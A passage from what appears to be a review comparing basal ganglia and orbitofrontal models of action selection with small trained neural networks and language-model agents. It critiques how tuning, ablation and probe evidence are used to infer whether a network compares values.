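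An earlier simulation by the same group, in Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave's *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (1998), showed a similar failure. The model received bids of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. When intact, it released the first action, kept it going when the weaker bid arrived, and switched when the stronger one did. With the same connection cut, the output for the first action rose as soon as the weaker rival appeared.

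The middle row is still a problem because the two strongest bids both have outputs slightly below the resting level, so neither is clearly released or blocked. Loops through the cortex can help. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) describes an extended model in which lifting the inhibition on a channel also excites the part of the cortex that sent the bid, which strengthens the bid. If this feedback raises the first bid from 0.6 to 0.8, its output falls to zero and its rival's rises to 0.23. Prescott and colleagues report cleaner switching between closely matched bids with these loops. When the model controlled a robot, it chose actions well under a wide range of conditions, but its behaviour partly broke down when several bids were very high.

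Dopamine also changes the result. With λ at zero, the winning output for bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 rises to 0.24, above the resting level, so the strongest bid fails to release its action. This is reminiscent of Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose dopamine and have trouble starting movements. With λ at 0.4, the closely matched bids of 0.6 and 0.55 both get outputs of zero, and the model releases two actions together. The same wiring can release one action, two or none, so a researcher who finds such a circuit in an artificial network should test it over a range of conditions.

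All these models come from one group of collaborators, but some models from other groups also select actions. *Untangling Basal Ganglia Network Dynamics and Function* describes a network of spiking neurons based on measured connections and firing rates, a design that did not guarantee it would select actions. With channels only in the direct pathway, it selected single actions over a limited range of inputs and released two when the inputs were high. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* (Girard, Lienard and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model of the monkey basal ganglia could select actions even though its direct and indirect pathways overlapped heavily. These results make the selection theory more plausible, but they can't show that a living brain uses the circuit this way.

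### An optimal switch

In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) started from a theory of optimal decisions and asked which circuit could carry it out. In their model, cortical neurons add up noisy evidence for each option, and the salience y_i is proportional to the total so far. The model computes the probability that each option is correct and selects an option as soon as its probability reaches a threshold. With two options, no other method reaches a given accuracy in less time on average. With more than two, the method approaches this optimum as the allowed error rate approaches zero.

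Bogacz and Gurney write the output of each channel as

output_i = −y_i + ln Σ exp(y_k)

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that option i is right. The output falls as the probability rises, just as the output nuclei should fall silent for the winning action. The formula has the same shape as the simplified rule, with a focused term that lowers one output and a shared term that raises them all. But the shared term grows slowly. Going from one bid to ten equal bids adds only ln 10, or about 2.3.

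The subthalamic nucleus and external pallidum can compute the shared term between them. Let each subthalamic channel have activity exp(y_i − GPe), and let GPe = T − ln T. Adding up the channels gives

T = Σ exp(y_k) × exp(−T) × T

Cancelling T from both sides leaves exp(T) = Σ exp(y_k), so T is the logarithm that the formula needs.

This derivation uses the anatomy of the basal ganglia but not the firing properties of their cells, so it predicts those properties. Subthalamic cells should fire at a rate that grows exponentially with their input, which is unusual for neurons, and pallidal cells should respond roughly linearly. Published recordings fit both predictions reasonably well. However, Bogacz and Gurney tested the subthalamic prediction on only seven data sets and fitted a separate curve with two free parameters to each, so the test wasn't very demanding.

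They also simulated choices among ten options with an error rate of 1%. A version with exactly linear pallidal cells took 607 milliseconds on average. A model with mutual inhibition took 628 milliseconds, and a simple race to a threshold took 676. Tuning two parameters of the linear version reduced its time to 545 milliseconds.

In this theory, selection takes longer when the options are closely matched, but the switch still eventually releases one action as long as evidence keeps arriving. Suppose that, without noise, y grows by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 per time step for the three options. The first option reaches a probability of 95% after about 15 steps. If y grows by 0.55 per step for the second option instead, this takes about 59 steps.

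The word "optimal" applies to tasks like judging the moving dots. In an economic choice, extra time may give the chooser only a less noisy estimate of the values.

Subtracting the same amount from every y in the formula leaves every output unchanged. Bogacz and Gurney show that options can therefore also compete in the cortex without changing what the basal ganglia do. Damaging this cortical competition might not affect choices, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it was never there.

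Artificial networks often end with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The output above is minus the logarithm of a softmax, so many agents contain an exact copy of this "optimal switch". Because the softmax is built in as a final step, its presence is not evidence that the network learned to compare options.

### Go and NoGo

In Michael Frank's account, the direct striatal pathway instead carries a "Go" signal in favour of an action, and the indirect pathway carries a "NoGo" signal against it. A burst of dopamine after an unexpectedly good result strengthens Go, and a dip after a bad one strengthens NoGo. An action that has often led to punishment therefore ends up with a strong NoGo signal that blocks it.

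Bogacz and Gurney see this as compatible with their own model because their model covers only well-practised choices, while the NoGo pathway matters most during learning. In Frank's model, the subthalamic nucleus raises the threshold for acting when several responses have strong support, which is close to its role in Bogacz and Gurney's formula. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* adds that the same route can cancel a movement when a sudden reason to stop, such as a spider next to the cookie one is reaching for, excites the subthalamic nucleus.

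The Go and NoGo signals alone don't compare actions. Suppose action A has a Go signal of 5 and a NoGo signal of 2, and action B has 4 and 2. The net support is 3 for A and 2 for B. If each action needs a net support of at least 1, both pass, and B would pass whether or not A was available. The circuit compares A with B only if the two share something, such as the subthalamic threshold or a competition in the cortex. Similar signals in an artificial agent could easily be mistaken for a comparison between actions, because a network may weigh separate signals for and against an action without ever weighing two actions against each other.

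### Action values in the striatum

If the striatum receives bids, some of its cells should signal action values. Samejima and colleagues reported such neurons in monkeys in 2005, and Lau and Glimcher reported both action-value and chosen-value neurons in the monkey striatum in 2008. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* cites similar findings of action values in rats. On the selection theory, action values would be the input to the choice, while chosen values would come after it and might serve learning.

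In these experiments, unlike in the juice task, the animal usually has to learn which action brings more reward, so the experimenters estimate its action values from its past choices and rewards. Those estimates change slowly from trial to trial. Neurons' firing rates also drift slowly, for reasons that may be unrelated to value.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that standard tests can identify neurons as encoding action values when they do not. These tests assume that each trial is independent evidence. When a neuron's firing rate and an action's value both drift, neighbouring trials largely repeat one another, and the two signals can rise and fall together by chance. They found apparent action-value neurons even in data from unrelated experiments, in which the neurons had no connection to the values.

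A rough calculation shows how often a neuron unrelated to value can be mistaken for a value neuron. Suppose an experiment has 200 trials, and the action value on each trial has a correlation of 0.9 with its value on the trial before, as it would if the animal shifted its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If the neuron's firing is independent from trial to trial, a test at the 5% level will wrongly classify it as a value neuron 5% of the time. The rate rises to about 23% if its firing has a correlation of 0.5 from one trial to the next, and to about half if that correlation is 0.9.

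Their other criticism, which applies even if nothing drifts, is that the published experiments could not separate action values from other decision variables. For example, a neuron might track the difference between the values of left and right. A common analysis tests for an effect of each value separately and labels the neuron "action value" if it finds exactly one. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, the analysis will mislabel half of the neurons that encode only the difference.

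According to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, at least one of these two problems affects every study they examined. The striatum may still represent action values, but those studies had not established that it does. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defended the signals as robust and spread over more than one part of the brain. But if action values are that widespread, finding them in the striatum is weaker evidence that the striatum uses them to select actions.

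Researchers have more recently tried to create action values instead of only looking for them. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports recordings from 5,109 striatal units in eight mice. The experimenters found that stimulating dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area was enough to produce action-value signals in some striatal neurons. Controlling the dopamine makes the causal argument more convincing, but the values still came from a learning model, so they also change gradually, and the argument still depends on ruling out drift.

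### Two pathways active together

In 2013, Cui and colleagues used a new method to observe activity in the direct and indirect pathways separately in moving mice, and found that the two became active together. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, this joint activity began up to 500 milliseconds before the movement. If the direct pathway starts movements and the indirect pathway stops them, the two should instead take turns.

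The finding contradicts a simple model in which the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. It is compatible with action selection if the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway blocks competing actions. But *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* offers another explanation, in which both pathways process the same action. Single connections from the cortex reach striatal cells in both pathways, so both should respond, and the balance between them should reflect the reasons for and against that action.

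These explanations differ in what the active indirect-pathway cells represent. If the cells block rival actions, those active before a left turn should belong to the channel for turning right, but if they represent reasons against the left turn, they should belong to the channel for turning left. Measuring each pathway's total activity can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to know which action each cell belongs to.

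Results from interventions are mixed. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* reports that destroying the indirect pathway's striatal cells in mice made their choices worse, as expected if the pathway suppresses rival actions. Briefly silencing the same cells with light made choices better, which fits the Go and NoGo model. Adding the two theories together did not reproduce the results, because their opposite effects cancelled. The study proposes a model with a more complicated indirect pathway, but the results could also differ because the brain adjusted to the permanent damage.

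Earlier work cited in *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* found that the two kinds of cell were active together when an animal began a sequence of actions, but mostly at different times while the animal was carrying it out. An experiment that covered only the start of movements could therefore miss much of what the pathways do.

### Selecting an action or hurrying the choice

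In 2017, Thura and Cisek raised a more basic objection, that the basal ganglia don't select actions. On their account, the cortex selects the action, and the basal ganglia control how urgently the animal commits to it.

*Turning decisions into actions* describes later recordings that fit this view. While subjects deliberated, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex mostly reflected the evidence for each response, but activity in both parts of the globus pallidus mainly reflected urgency. It proposes that these signals combine in the premotor and motor cortex, where competition is weak at first, so several candidate actions can coexist. As urgency grows, the competition becomes winner-take-all, and the animal commits to one action.

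Suppose the support for two actions is 0.6 and 0.4, urgency multiplies both, and the animal acts when either result reaches 1. With an urgency of 1.5, the results are 0.9 and 0.6, so the animal doesn't act. With an urgency of 2, they are 1.2 and 0.8, so it takes the first action. In this example, urgency affects when the animal acts but not which action has more support.

Some of the older evidence for selection fits this account at least as well. Redgrave and colleagues supported their idea of salience with a finding from the monkey motor cortex that the overall strength of a population's activity influenced when the animal moved rather than where. If that strength were a bid in a competition between actions, it should also influence where the animal moved.

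An intervention could separate the two accounts. Strengthening the bid for one juice should shift the relative value ρ estimated from the choice curve. Increasing urgency should make the animal respond faster, and perhaps less consistently if it has less time to weigh the offers, but should not change ρ. The test is harder when actions rather than juices compete, because stimulating one side of the brain can favour movements to the other side for purely motor reasons.

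Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, notes that many output cells become more active during behaviour, whereas theories based on lifting inhibition predict that they will fall silent. The selection models predict increases in the losing channels, so increases alone don't refute them. Humphries also notes that the output nuclei have far fewer cells than the regions they control, and that their output seems to carry many codes. He proposes that each output cell sets the strength of one pattern of influence over its targets, and that many patterns combine to shape activity in the cortex or control an eye movement. On this view, an output cell need not belong to a single action, and searching for one on-off gate per action would miss the mechanism.

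### Tests for artificial agents

The selection models suggest looking for two kinds of signal in an agent, bids and releases. When only the alternatives to action B change, the bid for B should stay the same, but its release should change. In the simplified model, bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 give B an output of 0.15, which blocks it. If the first bid drops to 0.1, B's output falls to zero, which releases it, though its own bid is still 0.4. A unit that only reports the agent's decision would also follow the release, so the test also requires finding the bid of the action that lost.

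Losing actions should be suppressed more strongly as the competition grows. Raising the first bid from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the output that suppresses B from 0.15 to 0.25, even though B had already lost. An agent that checks each action against its own fixed threshold would not show this change. But normalisation layers that shrink every signal when one grows would produce the same pattern without selecting anything. So the researcher also has to remove the suppression and see whether the agent starts to take actions that should have lost, much as the rats with a silenced substantia nigra could not help biting.

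The action-value problem is easier to avoid in artificial agents than in brains if the value depends only on what the agent sees. The researcher can then clear the network's hidden state before every trial and present the situations in random order, so nothing can drift. But if the agent learns values during an episode and stores them in its hidden state, clearing the state erases them. The state therefore has to carry over between trials, and a unit that only counts time steps will correlate with any value that rises during the episode. Researchers can check for this by comparing each unit with the values from its own episode and with those from many other episodes of the same length. If the correlation is about as strong with the other episodes, the unit probably isn't tracking value.

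## Small artificial networks trained on the same choice tasks

Researchers know every connection in a small artificial network trained on the juice task, unlike in an animal, so they can check whether the units with OFC-like tuning are the ones that make the choice. Four such studies reached different answers, largely because the researchers built and trained their networks differently.

### A value network that does not choose

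Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained two 100-unit recurrent networks together. A recurrent network has loops, so its activity at one moment affects its activity at the next. The decision network receives the offers and selects one of three actions: keep looking at the centre, choose left or choose right. The value network receives the decision network's activity and selected actions, and predicts how much reward the trial will bring. It sends nothing back to the decision network during a trial.

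The value network's prediction matters only for learning. After each batch of trials, the training procedure changes the decision network's weights in the direction

Σt ∇ log π(at) × (Rt − vt)

π(at) is the probability that the decision network gave to the action it took at time t, and ∇ log π(at) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. Rt is the reward from time t until the end of the trial, and vt is the value network's prediction of it. Each drop of B brings a reward of 0.1, so choosing four drops brings 0.4. Training makes this choice more likely if the prediction was 0.35, because the reward was 0.05 higher, and less likely if the prediction was 0.45. Deleting the value network after training would not change any choices.

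The decision network learned to trade quality against quantity. When Song and colleagues set one drop of A to be worth 2.2 drops of B, the fitted relative value was 2.0, and when they set it to 4.1, the fitted value was 4.0. The value network does not choose, but its active units included all three groups found in OFC. About 60% followed the offer value of A or B, 20% followed the chosen value, and 20% followed only the choice.

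This is expected because the value network needs both offer values and the choice to predict the reward, and its prediction is the chosen value. A circuit that makes the choice would contain the same three signals, but the choice would be its output rather than an input. So a researcher who finds all three signals together can't tell from that alone whether the circuit makes the choice or predicts the reward.

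The decision network may also have had such tuning. Song and colleagues report that it contained units with diverse tuning, but they don't give a similar breakdown. The value network gets all its information about the offers from the decision network, so the amounts must be present there in some form. *Emergence of cognitive variables is subject to architectural constraints* (Antolín, 2026) describes a clearer division in a similar pair of networks. The network that acts carried mainly the difference between the values, while the network that predicts reward carried the values of the individual juices. The result is preliminary because it comes from a conference poster, but it suggests that a search for offer values could lead to the network that predicts reward instead of the one that acts.

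Song and colleagues propose that value signals in the brain may likewise be essential for learning a task but not for doing it. This fits the finding that rats kept making familiar choices with their OFC silenced. In their model, training sometimes succeeded without the value network, but much less reliably.

### Random connections with the right tuning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, found OFC-like tuning in the untrained units of a reservoir network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. The reservoir has 500 units, and each unit has a 10% chance of connecting to any other. Two inputs carry the amounts of juice A and juice B, each as a fraction of the largest amount of that juice on offer. The reservoir sends its activity to two output units, one per juice, and a softmax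 turns their activity into a choice.

Training changes only the connections from the reservoir to the outputs. After each trial, the connection from reservoir unit i to the output for the chosen juice changes by

Δwi = η (r − E[r]) (yi − 0.2)

where r is the reward, E[r] the expected reward, yi the unit's activity and η the learning rate (not the choice consistency from earlier sections). A reward above expectation strengthens the connections from units that were more active than 0.2 and weakens those from less active units.

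Zhang and colleagues then sorted the reservoir units with an analysis similar to Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's, using activity from the first half second after the offers appeared. They found units in nine of the ten categories from the monkey study, including offer value, chosen value and chosen juice. The missing category was the ratio of the unchosen value to the chosen value, which was rare in monkeys. The proportions did not match the monkey data exactly, but they stayed similar across changes in input strength, noise and offer timing.

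These labels are misleading for reservoir units. A drop of A is worth two drops of B in this task, but that ratio is used only to calculate reward and never reaches the reservoir. A unit labelled "offer value A" therefore tracks the amount of A rather than its value. A unit labelled "chosen juice" cannot reflect the choice, because the choice is made at the outputs, which do not feed back into the reservoir.

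Random units can appear to encode the chosen value or the choice because these variables are correlated with simple combinations of the two offer values. Suppose the two values vary independently and evenly over the same range, and the chooser always takes the larger. The sum of the values then has a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen value, and their difference has a correlation of 0.82 with the choice. So a unit that both inputs happen to excite will resemble a chosen-value cell, and a unit that A excites and B inhibits will resemble a chosen-juice cell. The second resemblance is stronger if the unit's activity levels off, because its output is then closer to a yes-or-no signal. Testing the sum and the difference as rival variables will identify many of these units, but among 500 random units, a few will probably still fit the chosen value or the choice best.

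The slope test from the monkey recordings derives the relative value of two juices from a chosen-value cell's responses to them. Even this test could give a false positive here, because the reservoir's inputs are fractions of the largest offer. If offers go up to 3 drops of A and 6 drops of B, a drop of A changes its input by 1/3 and a drop of B by 1/6. A unit with equal connections from both inputs would then respond twice as strongly to a drop of A, which matches the 2:1 preference exactly, though the unit has learned nothing about it. This coincidence is likely because experimenters often choose ranges that make the two juices comparable in value.

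Changing the preference while keeping the amounts the same would expose the coincidence. If a drop of A became worth four drops of B and the outputs were retrained to match, the reservoir units would respond as before and the ratio of slopes would stay at 2. A simpler check is to count the tuned units in an untrained copy of the network. If the copy has about as many, training did not produce the tuning.

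Zhang and colleagues argue that the OFC may resemble a reservoir, which would explain why its cells carry so many different variables. If so, the tuning of the cells would still reveal little about how the choice happens, because everything specific to the task would lie in the connections leading out of the OFC.

### A network without specialised units

A network can also choose well without any units that look like offer-value cells. In *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018) trained feedforward networks, which have no loops, to choose between two gambles. The four inputs are the size and probability of the reward on the left and on the right. They feed three layers of 20 units each, followed by two output units, one for each side. The network chooses the side with the larger output. The researchers trained 300 networks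 from different random starting weights for 3,000 trials each, and analysed the last 1,000 trials.

On average, the networks picked the better gamble about 85% of the time, and most of their mistakes came when the gambles were close in expected value (reward size multiplied by probability). That accuracy is similar to monkeys' in such tasks, but it does not show that the networks computed expected values. A rule that rescales reward size to run from 0 to 1 and adds it to the probability would pick the gamble with the higher expected value in 11 out of 12 pairs, or 92%, if reward size and probability vary evenly and independently.

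In every layer, units that responded more as one gamble improved tended to respond less as the other improved. The correlation between their tuning to the two expected values was −0.58 in the first layer, −0.90 in the second and −0.93 in the third. Balasubramani and colleagues also found that units more sensitive to the left gamble tended to be slightly more sensitive to the right one (a correlation of 0.08). If each unit had fired more for its own offer and ignored the other, the tuning correlations could still have been negative, but the units most sensitive to the left gamble would have been the least sensitive to the right one. Together, the figures suggest that most units gave the two gambles similar weight with opposite signs, so their activity roughly followed the value difference.

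The same unit responded differently to gambles with the same expected value, such as an 80% chance of a 0.2 reward and a 20% chance of a 0.8 reward, so the units did not have a pure value signal either. More than 80% of units carried information about each of the variables tested: reward size, probability, position and choice. Balasubramani and colleagues conclude that valuation, comparison and selection were not separate stages, and that a rough comparison began in the first layer and became sharper in later ones.

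Training reduced the gap between the reward and the output for the chosen side, so each output learned to predict the reward on its own side. A built-in step then picked the larger prediction. This training goal does not require opposed tuning, because the reward on the left does not depend on what is on offer on the right. Balasubramani and colleagues think the network compares the gambles through opposed tuning. They also report that the results barely changed when they added a single output unit that gave the choice directly, so the opposed tuning doesn't seem to depend on the two-output design.

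Balasubramani and colleagues silenced random units, from 5% to 75% of a layer. Performance declined gradually, and most on hard choices. The gradual decline shows that the network does not depend on a few crucial units. The greater loss on hard choices does not show that the opposed tuning causes the choice, because most kinds of damage would impair hard choices first. A causal test would require removing the opposed tuning while leaving both values readable.

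They acknowledge that a network trained on a single task may have little need for specialised parts, and that training on several tasks might produce them.

### Networks trained on five tasks

Battista and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, and their study comes closest to explaining how a trained network makes an economic choice. Their networks have 256 recurrent units, of which 80% can only excite other units and 20% can only inhibit them. The inputs give the amounts and probabilities of the goods, a signal to wait and a cue for the current task. One set of outputs selects the action and another predicts the reward. Both sets read from the same recurrent units, unlike in Song and colleagues' design.

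In the five tasks, the networks chose between two goods that varied in amount, two goods that varied in amount and probability, two bundles of goods, three goods offered at once, and two goods shown one after the other. The networks learned by reinforcement, from rewards alone. Each network trained until it completed at least 99% of test trials without responding too early and took the best offer on at least 90% of them. All twenty networks, which had different random starting weights, reached this standard, and the relative values fitted to their choices closely matched the ones Battista and colleagues had set.

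No input specifies how much a good is worth, so the network must store what it learns about this somewhere. To find out where, Battista and colleagues trained another 50 networks on only the task with amounts and probabilities. They varied the worth of good C from one to five times that of good E, with ten networks for each level. The average strength of the connections from the input for C's amount accounted for 84% of the variance in the relative value implied by the networks' choices.

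This is much better evidence than tuning in one network, because the preferences differed by design and the connections differed with them. It is still a correlation, and a more direct test would be to strengthen those connections in one trained network and check that its preference for C rises by the expected amount. The result also need not hold for networks in general. In the reservoir network, for example, the preference can only be in the output connections, because only those learn.

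Battista and colleagues also claim that the networks learned to multiply amount by probability. They trained ten networks on offers in which either only the amounts varied, with both probabilities fixed at 50%, or only the probabilities varied, with both amounts fixed at half their maximum. These networks then chose accurately when amounts and probabilities varied together. Battista and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence for multiplication because, they argue, an additive rule would fail.

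But a rule that adds the amount, as a fraction of its maximum, to the probability would also make every choice correctly in training. On the new offers, if they were evenly spread, it would be right more than 92% of the time, so the networks' slight drop in accuracy on those offers fits this rule too. A better test would use offers on which adding and multiplying lead to different choices. For example, if a drop of C is worth two drops of E, then 2.5 drops of C at 50% have an expected value of 2.5 drops of E, and 9 drops of E at 20% have an expected value of 1.8. With maximum amounts of 5 drops for C and 10 for E, addition gives 1.0 for the C offer and 1.1 for the E offer, so it favours the wrong one. The activity inside the networks is better evidence for multiplication. With the recurrent connections removed, the products of amount and probability explained this activity better than the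 sums did.

### OFC-like tuning and learned inhibition

The networks developed all three OFC signals. After the offers appeared, offer-value tuning peaked first, then chosen-value tuning, then choice tuning. For the most common variables, up to 40% or 50% of units were tuned at once.

The criterion for tuning was lenient, however. A variable had to explain only 0.5% of the variation in a unit's activity, and each unit got the label of the variable that explained the most. Battista and colleagues define the sum and difference of the values as candidate variables, but the list they give for sorting the units contains only the offer values, the chosen value and the choice. With that list, a unit that carried only the sum would get the label "chosen value" in their simplest task, because the chosen value would explain 75% of the variation in its activity and each offer value only 50%. A unit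 that carried only the difference would get the label "choice".

They also report that the most strongly tuned units formed distinct categories. For each of these units, they subtracted the share of activity explained by one variable from the share explained by another, and the differences clustered at the two extremes. But such clusters can appear without categories. If units combine two independent values as cos θ × VC + sin θ × VE, with θ spread evenly, the two shares are cos² θ and sin² θ, and their difference is cos 2θ. About 29% of units would then have a difference within 0.1 of an extreme, and only 6% within 0.1 of zero.

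To find how the options compete, Battista and colleagues grouped units by label and by whether they excite or inhibit, then averaged the connections between groups over the 20 networks. Excitatory units for choosing C strongly drove the inhibitory units for C, which strongly inhibited the excitatory units for choosing E. The same held with C and E swapped. They call this pattern competitive recurrent inhibition and found it in all five tasks. Each option has its own inhibitory units, which act mainly on the units for the other option, whereas in Wang's hand-built model both options share one pool of inhibitory cells.

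The designers decided which units could excite and which could inhibit, but training produced this arrangement of connections. Because the group labels depend on the lenient sorting, some "choice" units may carry value differences instead. The inhibition would still exist, but the competing units could be carrying a graded comparison rather than a finished choice.

Battista and colleagues attribute to this inhibition the fact that some units become less active as value rises. All the inputs to the recurrent units are excitatory, so a unit can respond less to a better offer only if other units inhibit it. In networks generally, though, negative tuning alone is not a sign of competition. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, simulated a network that works out the value of a single item from its features, with no alternative to compare it with. When they matched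 the network's overall activity to human recordings, between 49.8% and 65.6% of its units became more active as value rose, and the rest became less active.

### Removing all the loops

To separate valuation from comparison, Battista and colleagues set every connection between the recurrent units to zero. The networks could no longer choose, but the activity driven directly by the inputs still carried information about value. They conclude that the input connections compute values and the recurrent connections compare them.

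One objection is that the difference between the values also survived. Battista and colleagues analysed the remaining activity with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a population's activity varies most. The two main patterns followed the sum and the difference of the values. If the difference is present without the loops, it is unclear what comparison is left for the loops to make.

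The objection is weaker than it looks, because the analysis itself can do the subtracting. Suppose two units have the activities

r1 = 2VC + VE

r2 = VC + 2VE

If two responses are r1 = 2VC + VE and r2 = VC + 2VE, both rise with both values, and neither subtracts one value from the other. When the values vary independently and equally, the main pattern is r1 + r2, which equals 3(VC + VE), and the other is r1 − r2, which equals VC − VE. A difference in this analysis therefore shows only that the activity contains both values in different mixtures. Battista and colleagues' own simple model behaves this way. When each of its units received only one offer, the main patterns followed the separate values. After they added units that received both offers, the patterns became the sum and the difference.

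However, the outputs could also do the subtracting. If the output for C read from r1 and the output for E read from r2, a softmax would favour C whenever VC was larger, without any loops. Balasubramani and colleagues' network chooses without loops, so they are not necessary for comparing two offers in general, even if Battista and colleagues' trained networks depend on them.

The failure of those networks is also hard to interpret because removing every loop disrupts much more than comparison. Behaviour was measured by how many trials the network completed, which required waiting for the signal and then responding. A network that responded too early would fail even if its comparison still worked. The outputs had also learned to read the activity of the intact network, and the activity without loops may be too weak or too different for them to use. In the task with one offer after another,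 the loops have to hold the first offer in memory, so removing them would ruin performance even if they played no part in comparison.

Cutting only the connections from each option's inhibitory units to the other option's excitatory units would test whether the network uses its loops to compare values. If these connections carry out the comparison, choices should become less consistent, while the network still completes its trials and the relative value of the goods stays about the same. This is a better test than removing the loops and retraining the outputs, because outputs that can read both values can learn to compare them. Success after retraining would show only that the network could manage without loops, not that it had done so before. The repository *aldobattista/neural-circuit-economic-choice*, by Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, provides the scripts for training the networks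 and generating their activity, so other researchers could try cutting these connections.

### Silencing groups of units

In one narrower intervention, Battista and colleagues silenced every unit whose activity fell as an offer value or the chosen value rose. Accuracy dropped substantially in all five tasks. These units therefore do more than reflect the results of the competition, although the experiment doesn't show what they contribute.

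They then silenced one labelled group at a time in the task with amounts and probabilities. Silencing either the inhibitory choice units or the excitatory chosen-value units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory choice units. The chosen-value units in Battista and colleagues' networks therefore seem to contribute to the choice, rather than serving only to predict reward. By contrast, silencing the chosen-value units in Song and colleagues' value network could not affect a trained network's choices.

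A drop in accuracy alone would not show whether the errors are random or biased towards one option. According to the wiring diagram, silencing the inhibitory units for C should release the excitatory units for E from inhibition and push choices towards E, while silencing the inhibitory units for E should push choices towards C. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units would give a baseline for each group, since the groups differ in size.

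The networks also reused units across tasks. In one representative network, some units were active in every task, and silencing them impaired performance in all five. Other units were active mainly when the offers came one after the other, and silencing them impaired mainly that task. In a separate experiment, networks trained only on choices among three goods could immediately choose between two with high accuracy. This is modest evidence that the learned comparison is general, but it does not show that the networks could rank two goods they had never seen together, because every pair had appeared among the three.

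### Tuning without comparison, and choice without the tuning

Suppose a researcher concluded that a network compares values whenever it contained units specialised for offer value, chosen value and choice, and that it does not whenever such units were missing. The four studies would give these results:

| Network | OFC-like specialised units | Where the options compete | Researcher's conclusion |
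|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, value network | yes | in the separate decision network | false positive |
| Zhang and colleagues, reservoir | yes, without training | at the outputs, through a built-in softmax | false positive |
| Balasubramani and colleagues | no | gradually across the layers, then in a built-in step | false negative |
| Battista and colleagues | yes, alongside many mixed units | among the recurrent units, through learned inhibition | probably correct |

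The two false positives have different causes. Song and colleagues' value network learned signals that help predict reward, so its tuning would differ from that of an untrained copy and should shift when preferences change. Only an intervention would show that these signals have no effect on the choice. For the reservoir, comparison with an untrained copy is more informative than an intervention. Silencing its "chosen juice" units might well impair choices, because the outputs read from them, but this would not show that those units had compared anything.

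Whether this is a false negative depends on what counts as a learned comparison. The units in Balasubramani and colleagues' network learned to weigh the gambles against each other, which a researcher looking only for offer-value cells would miss. But one option's units did not suppress another's, and the final choice of the larger output was built in. Ablation has the same problem, because more than 80% of the units carried information about the reward on the left. Silencing all of them would disable nearly the whole network, and the resulting failure would not show how the network compared the gambles.

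## Value signals and choice in game-playing agents and language models

The small networks learned tasks that neuroscientists had designed. Larger agents learn from text or from games, and their designers don't try to make them resemble a brain. Many are built on language models, which are networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A language model acts as an agent when researchers describe a situation in its input text, called a prompt, and carry out whatever action it writes.

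These agents often choose badly, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked why in *Represented but Not Used*. An agent that keeps walking into the same dead end may have no signal for how good its options are, or it may have one but not use it when choosing.

### A grid and a shop

Luo and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which have about 7, 20 and 32 billion weights. In the grid task, the agent moves one cell at a time on a 5×5 map and can observe only the four neighbouring cells. The prompt lists every cell observed so far, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. Within the 24-step limit, the smallest model reached the goal on 13% of 1,400 maps and the other two on 55% and 58%.

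The value of a move a in situation s is

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s_a is the cell that the move leads to, g is the goal and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map as known so far. Cells not yet observed count as free. If moving up leaves three steps to go and moving left leaves five, the values are −3 and −5. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict all four values from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

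The other task uses WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent gets a request, searches, clicks on products and buys one, then receives a reward from 0 to 1 based on how well the purchase fits the request. A click's value can't be read from a map, so Luo and colleagues let the agent continue 40 times from each click and averaged the final rewards. This value depends on the agent's later mistakes as well as the product, so a suitable product has a low value if the agent tends to leave without buying it. For this task, the probe used the activity at each product's identifier in the prompt to predict which of two products had the higher value.

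### A probe that ranks actions better than the agent

Luo and colleagues then checked whether the probe and the agent each favoured the better action:

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
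| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

They call this gap "value-policy dissociation" and stress how lopsided it is. But the lopsidedness adds little to the accuracy figures, because the difference between the two middle columns always equals the probe's accuracy minus the agent's. For the smallest model in the grid, 58.3 − 1.8 and 97.9 − 41.4 both equal 56.5. The table shows that a trained probe ranks actions better than the agent does, but not whether the model itself evaluates them.

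If the agent relied on the signal that the probe reads, it should choose better when that signal ranks the products correctly. The shop figures show no sign of this. The three agents chose correctly in 48%, 52% and 50% of the states where the probe was right, and in 53%, 72% and 48% of the states where the probe was wrong.

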